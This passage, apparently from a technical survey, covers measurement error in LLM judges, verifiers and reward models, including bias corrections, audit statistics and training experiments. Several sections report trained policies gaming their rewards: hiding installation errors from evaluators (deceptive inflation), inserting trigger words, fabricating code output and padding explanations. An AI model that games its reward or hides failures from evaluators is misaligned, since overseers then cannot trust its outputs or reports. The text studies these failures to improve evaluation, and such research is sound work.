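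Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an uncorrected pass rate is too high when θ is below FPR / (FPR + FNR) and too low when θ is above it. In the first example, this threshold is 40%, so a model that is right 20% of the time gets a pass rate of 25%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 77.5%. The real difference of 70 points shrinks to 52.5, which is 70 multiplied by J.

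The interval has to include the uncertainty in the audit as well as in the new batch. If the batch has n outputs and the audit labelled m₀ wrong and m₁ right ones, the standard error is approximately

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁ ] / J

With the figures above, the 95% interval for θ is about 77% to 83%. Treating the verdicts as perfect would give an interval of about 69% to 71%, which misses the true value. The FNR term is the largest of the three, so labelling more right answers would narrow the interval most. Lee and colleagues automate this choice by labelling a pilot of about 10 outputs of each kind, then using the results to allocate the remaining labels.

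### When the correction fails

The formula divides by J, so any mistake in the error rates affects the estimate more as J shrinks. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that J must not be zero, but the estimate becomes useless well before J reaches zero. The estimated share of right answers can also be negative, as it is with an FPR of 10% and a pass rate of 5%, which is a sign that the audited rates don't apply to this batch.

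The more serious problem is using one policy's error rates for another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a new mix of right and wrong outputs if errors depend only on whether an output is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that condition doesn't hold. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

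| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate worse and still produced an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, which get less weight as J falls. Its estimate here was in the right direction, but its interval narrowly missed the true value.

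Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning, but a small difference does not guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the two values of J were compatible and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. This evidence comes from two subjects and two fairly small models, but pass rates are most often used to compare two policies, so it makes sense to collect labels from both.

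The corrected result also depends on what the oracle counts as right. If the experts labelled whether each output meets the criterion, the result is the share of outputs that meet it.

### Correcting the training signal

Cai and colleagues apply similar algebra to individual rewards during training. Their backward correction replaces each reward of 0 or 1 with

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

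With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 15%, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.2 and a rejected one gets −0.13. A right answer passes 85% of the time, so its reward averages 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its reward averages 0. A perfect verifier would give the same averages. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and when J is small, the individual rewards become very large and make training erratic.

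The forward correction needs only the FNR. It multiplies the policy update for an accepted answer by FNR (+0.15 in the example) and the update for a rejected one by FNR − 1 (−0.85). These weights average 0 for a right answer and −0.75, or −J, for a wrong one. On average, training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which moves probability towards the right ones. The FPR affects only the size of the average step, so the developer doesn't need to measure it.

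Neither correction works if the developer applies it to the rewards before GRPO calculates its weights. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so 1.2 and −0.13 produce the same weights as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore replace GRPO's weights with their corrected values.

An appeals process can estimate the false negative rate (FNR) during training. A small language model rechecks a random sample of rejections, and the developer scales up the number it overturns to cover all rejections. In the invented audit, rechecking 30 of the 300 rejections would overturn about 12, which implies about 120 wrong rejections in total. Treating all 700 accepted answers as right gives an FNR of 120 / 820, or 14.6%, close to the true 15%. This estimate gets worse if the checker accepts many wrong answers.

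Appeals with the forward correction raised average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over ordinary rule-based rewards across four models. Rewarding the overturned answers without changing the weights did worse than the ordinary rewards for three of the four models. This is surprising because Xu and colleagues reported gains from a similar fix.

Both methods assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. They still helped in a test that violated this assumption, where the simulated FNR was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Average scores were 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one, compared with 17.6 without either. But Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against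 false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. Moya and colleagues propose a correction for accepted errors, but it needs labels from audits during training, which adds back the cost of using the oracle.

### Auditing a reward model under changed inputs

A Bradley-Terry reward model scores answers rather than accepting or rejecting them, so its basic error rate is the share of pairs it ranks in the wrong order. That share can stay constant while the model becomes less reliable. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the probability that the model assigns to the better answer.

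The audit uses the same pairs before and after a change that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as a typo in the prompt or different formatting in the answers. Suppose the average probability falls from 0.82 to 0.79 over 400 pairs, and the individual falls have a standard deviation of 0.10. The effect size is 0.03 / 0.10, or 0.3, even though the model may still rank every pair correctly.

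To test whether chance could explain the fall, the auditor randomly keeps or flips the sign of each pair's change, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and the real average would look like one of the recalculated averages. An average fall of 0.03 would be six standard errors from zero, so almost none of the recalculated averages would be that far from zero. Zang and colleagues test ten kinds of perturbation and adjust the results to limit the share of false discoveries, because ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

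The paper calls a model unsuitable for a perturbation only if the fall is statistically significant and larger than a margin the user chooses. It defines this margin as a fall in probability but compares it with the effect size, which is in standard deviations. With a margin of 0.05, the model in the example would pass if the margin is read as a probability and fail if it is read in standard deviations. An auditor who uses the method should record the margin's unit.

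### Chains of judges

Many scores come from several instruments used in sequence. Huang and colleagues, for example, send an answer to a language model only if the matcher rejects it. This raised recall by about 3 points while precision stayed above 98%.

Suppose two judges each have an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 15%, and their errors are independent. If an output needs approval from both, the FPR falls to 1% but the FNR rises to about 28%. If either approval is enough, the FPR is 19% and the FNR about 2%. When the judges make the same mistakes, adding the second changes neither rate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. Multiplying separate error rates can therefore give a badly wrong result, so it is safer to audit the whole chain as one instrument.

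Errors can also enter before anyone judges the output. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, considers evaluations in which one model writes the tasks, another plays the user and a third judges the result. He proposes an upper limit on the validity of the final score:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Caban presents this limit as an unproved heuristic. It assumes the losses are independent, and "valid signal" has no agreed unit. He couldn't calculate the limit for any of the five benchmark configurations he examined, because none had usable data on the judging stage. The formula is most useful as a reminder that a good judge can't recover signal lost to bad tasks.

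### When the experts disagree

All these calculations assume that the oracle's labels are correct. Lee and colleagues assume that the experts agree, or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. For anything less clear-cut than arithmetic, the auditor should have at least two experts label the same outputs separately, and measure how often their labels match before the experts discuss them.

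Raw agreement can be misleading when most outputs are right. Two experts who each approve 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time, so observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.56. The two bankers in Dücker and colleagues' study also agreed on about 92% of criteria, but the agents' work met only about two thirds of the criteria, so chance agreement would be lower and kappa is roughly 0.82.

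Cohen's kappa suits two fixed experts who label every output. Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa for a rotating panel of constant size, and Krippendorff's alpha when some labels are missing or the ratings are on a scale. He proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether to deploy a system. The 0.70 and 0.80 thresholds are his own suggestions. High agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right, since they may share a misunderstanding.

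The auditor should then find out why the experts disagreed. Sometimes one of them overlooked something, and a third expert can decide the label. If both read the output carefully but interpreted the target sentence differently, a vote would hide the ambiguity, so someone has to rewrite the sentence and the experts have to relabel the affected outputs.

Experts will still disagree about some answers, often the same ones that are hard for the instrument to grade. Suppose that, in the invented audit, the experts disagreed about 24 of the 200 answers labelled wrong, including 12 of the 20 that the matcher accepted. Without the disputed answers, the FPR is 8 of 176, or 4.5%, instead of 10%. The documentation should give both figures and keep the individual labels, so that readers with a stricter or more lenient view can recalculate the rate.

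## What training does to the properties left out

Training a model to raise a score can change properties the score doesn't measure. If a test suite ignores readability, publishing the model's pass rate has no effect on how readable its code is. Training the model on the same tests can make its code harder to read, because each update favours whatever raises the score, regardless of readability.

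Suppose an answer has two valuable properties, a and b, and its true value is √a + √b. The policy divides ten units of effort between them, so a + b = 10, but the instrument scores only a.

| a | b | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Training moves the policy down the table, and the score rises at every step. The true value rises only until a reaches 5. The square roots give each property diminishing returns, so extra effort adds more to the true value when it goes to the property that has received less. At (2, 8), shifting a little effort from b to a gains about 0.35 per unit from a and loses about 0.18 from b. At (8, 2), the same shift gains about 0.18 and loses about 0.35, so the true value falls.

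The score and the true value rise together in the first half of the run, but a developer who sees this early in training can't conclude that the score is safe to train on for longer. By a = 8, the true value has fallen back to its starting level, and with further training it falls below that level.

### When the omitted properties have to suffer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L properties of the world, and true utility increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so raising one property eventually means lowering another, and each property has a minimum value. An AI system optimises a proxy that leaves out at least one property and increases with each one it includes, until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value.

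Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted property ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the system could lower it further to increase a scored property and raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final. In the example above, b ends at 0.

The second theorem concerns the cost. Choose any level of true utility, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually push true utility down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

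- For every utility level, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
- The floor of at least one omitted property is low enough.

The first condition is also necessary, because without it there is some incomplete proxy that the system can maximise while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The second condition explains why the damage in the table is limited. True value can't fall below 3.16 because b can't fall below 0, but a customer's savings or a company's reputation can fall much further.

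Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is very hard to measure. Optimising a proxy that included any two of the four properties eventually left true utility below its starting level.

The theorem describes a system that optimises without limit, while real training stops when the budget runs out, so it doesn't show that a particular training run will do damage. It also assumes that the omitted properties compete with the scored ones for resources. Keeping code readable may take effort away from passing tests, but choosing the colour scheme of the project's website probably doesn't. For each property on the list of omissions, the designer can therefore ask whether the policy could raise its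 score by giving some of it up.

The same model suggests two remedies. The first is to have the system keep every omitted property constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard in practice because the omitted properties may be numerous and unknown. The second is to keep updating the proxy so that it always includes the properties where a small increase would currently do the most good per unit of resources. In the example, that means scoring property a at (2, 8) and stopping at (5, 5). The second remedy guarantees improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources and people update the proxy faster than the system can do harm.

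### When evaluators see only part of what happened

A property can also drop out of the score because the people who supply the preferences couldn't see it. A ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up to an answer about some web pages may never have seen those pages. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from such ratings. In the paper's model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from partial observations and prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns to reward what looks good to the evaluator.

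In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while the evaluator reads only a log. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the log shows the error, −6 if the agent hides it, and 0 if the agent never tried. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt, so an evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure will value it at −0.6. Hiding the error therefore scores 4.4 points higher than showing it, although the true value is 1 point lower. With these numbers, hiding scores higher as long as the evaluator thinks the chance that an empty log means a hidden failure is below five-sixths.

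Suspicion also causes problems. In a simulation where the evaluator was 90% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure, the agent attempted an installation it should have skipped, because skipping it would have looked like hiding a failure. In another example, the default log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. If the evaluator doubts that this means success, the agent learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

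Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their model, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. Compare a policy that is best according to RLHF but not in truth with one that is best in truth but not according to RLHF. The first policy must show at least one of these faults:

- **Deceptive inflation:** evaluators overestimate its work by more on average, and it looks better to them overall.
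- **Overjustification:** evaluators underestimate its work by less on average, but its true value is lower.

Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

A developer who knows what the evaluators could see can build that knowledge into the reward learning. In four tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the adapted version found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer.

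That limit comes from what the evaluator can see. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, their choices depend only on the average value of the two, so true values of 5 and 5 lead to the same choices as 10 and 0. Collecting more comparisons won't distinguish these pairs. The inventory for a reward model should therefore record what the labellers saw as well as what the model receives. A reward model may get the agent's full transcript, but if the labellers saw only the log, the labels contain no direct information about the rest.

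### Random errors

Omissions are specification errors, but verifier errors also affect training. Their pattern matters more than their number. The earlier matcher accepts 10% of wrong answers and has a J of 0.75. If its errors are random, right answers earn 0.75 more than wrong ones on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this gap affects the update. On average, training still moves in the right direction, but with a weaker signal.

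Every wrong answer has the same 10% chance of passing, whatever its wording or format, so the policy can't learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical analysis showing that the speed of learning is proportional to J when J is positive, and that learning drifts when J is 0 and goes backwards when J is negative. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

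Random reward errors sometimes do more than delay learning. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though J was still positive, at 0.4. In another study, with a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the original model, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. A delay becomes a permanent loss if training stops before the policy catches up.

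### Errors that the policy can trigger

A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, so the policy may learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a perfect verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Without the planted errors, both models went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

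False negatives planted in the verifier mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

Planted false positives did more lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to the right one, nearly all wrong answers were passing after about 50 training steps. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, which left little signal to learn from, and progress stopped.

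The worst case came from a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model put "Certainly" at the start of an ordinary worked solution, so the arithmetic stayed mostly intact. With "python", it wrote code and then made up the output because it couldn't run anything. Training rewarded that style of answer until the model stopped doing arithmetic.

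Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average training weight of the answers in a group that contain the trigger. The weights are calculated from the perfect verifier's scores. In the earlier group of eight answers with two correct, each correct answer had a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3, or 0.96. If it appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

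They then trained OLMo with a range of three-word-piece triggers. The outcome depended on the conditional advantage and on how often the untrained model already produced the trigger:

| | Trigger goes with right answers | Trigger goes with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Accuracy stalls at a plateau | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare before training | The trigger can spread, and accuracy stalls | The trigger fades and has little effect |

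An auditor can estimate both numbers before training by sampling answers from the policy and having an oracle label them, but only for triggers somebody has thought of.

The error rate alone predicts much less. In another test, the researchers halved the range of close answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false positive rate, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. One likely reason is that errors on both sides had roughly cancelled out, while the one-sided range pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates.

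With the perfect verifier used for one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. In most cases the policies still learned the trigger and combined it with correct arithmetic, so the false positive rate rose to nearly 100%.

These experiments used small models, one kind of arithmetic and errors that the researchers designed. But verifiers whose errors were not designed have shown similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that scored certain opening phrases too highly. A policy trained against this judge produced only such a phrase in 94% of its outputs.

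### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues work out when this happens. Write p for the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 30% to 45%. The average reward is up by 10 points, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 35% to 33%. In general, correctness falls when

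p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers are accepted.

They also derive when q grows. Sort the answers into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). Let s be the average direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make a group more likely. Then q grows when

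(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so the more accepted errors a policy already produces, the more they influence the next update. The first term can have either sign. Suppose correct answers are tidier than rejected ones, and accepted errors are tidier still. Learning to be tidy then helps the policy get more answers accepted, but it favours accepted errors over correct answers. If accepted errors are instead less tidy than correct answers, learning to be tidy favours the correct answers.

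In a simple simulation, the effect of training on correctness depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

### Why the training record can't settle the question

Developers keep the prompts, answers, rewards and parameter updates from a training run, but this record isn't enough in general to find errors that the reward model or verifier accepted.

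To prove this, Moya and colleagues imagine two worlds with the same policy and the same verifier. Every accepted answer is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the updates and the whole record follow the same pattern. An alarm that uses only this record must go off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. Even a developer who knows that errors exist can't tell from the record which accepted answers are wrong. Therefore, no automatic correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also making correct answers less likely.

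The theorem assumes no other source of information about correctness. A person who recognises a faulty proof is using knowledge that the verifier didn't supply. Similarly, the list of suspicious behaviours used by the Qwen team's monitor, described earlier, came from outside the reward.

Audits add this kind of information because a label for one accepted answer rules out every account of correctness that disagrees with it. The researchers use the labels to make the audited errors less likely, and adjust this correction so that it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate is growing at that moment. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so the probability that the correction takes from errors then goes to correct answers. Their guarantee requires the verifier to accept every right answer and the audits to cover every accepted error that the policy produces. The correction must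 also outweigh the verifier's pull towards errors.

In one experiment, Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When training included audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter of accepted answers, 95.2% were.

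The second figure is encouraging because a quarter is far less than the full coverage the theorem requires. However, the researchers planted the shortcut themselves, and every audited error was the same kind of copying. Labeling a quarter of all accepted answers is also a lot of work if each label takes an expert an hour.

### Removing one part of an exact verifier

It is usually hard to tell which fault in a verifier caused which damage, because nobody has the correct scores. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can calculate the correct scores. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain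 decisions and is scored on whether it cites exactly those features.

The researchers corrupted one part of this exact verifier at a time and trained against each corrupted version for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every answer, but these scores did not affect training. The average true score at the start was 0.731. In the table, selection error is the probability that the corrupted verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. Two values in the last column come from two training runs.

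| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks that no relevant feature is missing | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
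| Treats some similar features as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an old copy of the rules with one missing | 0.042 for the most important rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model picks out the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The third and fourth verifiers don't penalise irrelevant features, and the model trained against them learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision. In the first run with the third verifier, the verifier's average score on new cases was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

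The verifier that checked only the decision failed in a different way. Nearly every answer had the right decision, so all the answers in a group usually got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

The old copy of the rules did no measurable harm. Without the most important rule, it would give the wrong decision for 10.1% of possible requests, but it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on the order. Similarly, in the worked example at the start of this section, the score a measured true value poorly but happened to rank the states correctly up to a = 5.

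Arunkumar and colleagues found that the loss in true score, compared with exact training, roughly followed a formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a training signal

The factor β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first run with the third verifier, 82 of 150 steps had a signal. Using the table's selection error, the formula predicts a loss of 0.21, and the actual loss was about 0.20. For the verifier that checked only decisions, the formula predicts about half the actual loss.

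The researchers had fitted the formula to 13 completed runs, so they tested it again with different software and a second model. In ten new runs, the third verifier always lowered the true score, in seven of them by more than two standard errors. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage than pessimistic ones for the same selection error. But the losses were much smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. The formula is therefore useful for ranking verifiers by risk, but not for forecasting the size of a loss.

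The padding was also easy to miss afterwards. When the researchers tested the padded model on real access rules it hadn't seen in training, it cited nearly every feature. Its F1 score, 0.779, was still the highest of any model they compared, although the differences were within the margin of error. The problem was visible only in its precision, which was 0.702.

### Errors that did little harm

Some verifiers accept many wrong answers without corrupting the policy. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on the MBPP programming problems, five times with the original tests and five times with stricter ones. False positives from the original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. Gupta and Joshi put the difference at only 0.20 points on problems kept out of training, and report that wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800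 steps.

A likely reason is that these tests had no common weakness. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem usually won't help with the next, so there is no general habit to learn. If every problem shared a weakness, such as a judge that scores answers higher for containing one phrase, the policy could learn such a habit. Zhang could also predict where the errors would occur by checking the tests before training. The rank correlation between that check and the false positives that training later rewarded was 0.80. The check did not show whether rewarding those false positives would do any damage.

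Errors can still reduce accuracy when the policy has no trigger to learn. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were.

A policy may not discover an exploitable error during training. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, a false positive that occurred only half the time yielded too little reward and never spread. With another flawed judge, five of ten otherwise similar runs collapsed, so one run without a collapse is weak evidence that an instrument is safe. In a further study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The policy never exploited two of them and found the other six after 68 to 478 steps, so a 60-step pilot run would have missed them all.

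## Testing the instrument separately for training, selection and evaluation

An instrument can work well for one use and badly for another. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt, all equally likely. A is truly the best, followed by B, C and D, and two reward models score them:

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
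| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 5 of 6 | 0.1125 |

Model 1 is better for selection, because it scores A highest while Model 2 scores B highest. For training, Model 2 may be better at first, because its scores are much further apart and each update therefore moves the policy further away from C and D. If training continues long enough, though, optimizing against Model 2 will move the policy to B.

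### Picking the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection takes the highest-scoring of the N answers the policy writes to each prompt. Only the order of the scores matters, and mostly the order of the highest ones.

With a pass/fail verifier, the user receives one of the accepted answers. This example uses the error rates from the earlier audit, 10% for false positives and 15% for false negatives, and assumes that the errors are random. If the policy is right 30% of the time, a set of 16 answers will include at least one right answer 99.7% of the time. But 25.5% of all answers are right and accepted, while 7% are wrong and accepted, so an accepted answer is right only 78% of the time. Generating more answers doesn't change that share. On harder prompts, where the policy is right 5% of the time, an answer accepted by the same verifier is right only 31% of the time.

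Reducing the false positive rate to 1% would raise the 78% to 97%. With a reward model, a larger N means the chosen answer tends to have a higher score, and a few badly overrated answers among the top scores can make the chosen answers much worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy an imperfect verifier can reach depends on its behaviour near a false positive rate of zero, which small-scale tests can't predict. A selection test should therefore use the intended policy, prompts like the real ones and the N that users will get.

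### What RewardBench 2 predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the RewardBench test described earlier. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. One domain instead has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the model gives them similar scores.

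The researchers then used 113 reward models for best-of-N selection. A single policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its selections was 0.87. Scores in the mathematics domain predicted selection results well in mathematics and coding, but correlations were lower for PopQA, which tests factual recall, and IFEval, which tests following precise instructions. The overall correlation is strong evidence that the benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-N selection, at least for this policy.

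The benchmark was much less informative about training. The researchers trained the same policy against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. A comparison model that learned directly from the preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results. But when the reward models matched the policy, those scoring anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies about as good as the comparison model.

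PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the same base model, yet reward models built on Llama Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even when they had top benchmark scores. Results also fell when the reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. They tested only reward models that use the policy's tokenizer, so their results don't cover less closely related pairs.

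### Why accuracy on a fixed set can mislead

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy and training value can come apart. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders answers. The speed of training also depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for answers the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to

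(reward variance)^(−1/3)

In the opening example, Model 1 orders every pair correctly, but Model 2's variance is 900 times Model 1's. Other things being equal, the minimum training time is therefore nearly ten times longer with Model 1 than with Model 2.

A more extreme theorem covers a simplified policy in which every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter. For any such policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one, with accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of possible answers, that trains it much faster. A reward model would have exactly that accuracy if it ranked the best answer first and all the others in reverse order. Having one good answer at the top may be enough for training.

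The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Suppose a reward model separates nonsense from competent answers but scores all competent answers about the same. A weak policy can improve a lot by training with it, but a strong policy's answers will all get nearly equal scores. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that an imperfect reward model could produce better results than the true reward if its scores had higher variance.

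Variances should be compared on a common scale, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which should offset part of the effect of variance, though the researchers report that their conclusions also hold for methods of this kind. An inaccurate reward model with high variance can quickly train the policy to do the wrong thing.

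Huang and colleagues describe a more accurate verifier that worked less well for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with an answer matcher, and in some runs a small language model rechecked answers the matcher rejected.

| Model that rechecked rejections | Precision / recall on a fixed set | Policy's average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 55.0 |
| An off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.68 / 0.49 | 57.3 |
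| A version fine-tuned for verification | 0.73 / 0.62 | 55.6 |

Fine-tuning the checker and including the original question in its prompt made it more accurate. But the policy learned to exploit it, and most of the benefit of rechecking disappeared. The 55.6 comes from the best point in that run, so someone who kept the final model might have done worse.

Accuracy still matters. Gupta and Joshi report a best reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. But a developer also needs to test how the instrument handles bad outputs that a policy might discover. In Huang and colleagues' study, empty or garbled text fooled all the verifiers that wrote out their reasoning. Verifiers that returned a verdict directly were more robust, and a policy trained against one of them showed no reward hacking.

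An instrument that passes such a test can still fail in training. In another case that Gupta and Joshi cite, a process reward model resisted an automated attack but was exploited during training. Using an instrument for a different purpose can also make a policy worse. When researchers used a process reward model to reward whole answers instead of steps, a small policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

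The most relevant test is therefore a pilot training run with an independent check. *VeriCUA* (2026) ran such a test on agents that operate computer programs, logging every judge verdict during training and comparing it with an executable check of the outcome. A judge trained for the task agreed with the check more often than an untrained judge did, by 4.2 percentage points in the first half of training and 3.2 in the second. A developer can also rephrase the policy's answers and score them again. In one experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared after rephrasing, which suggests that much of the gain came from wording.

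### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

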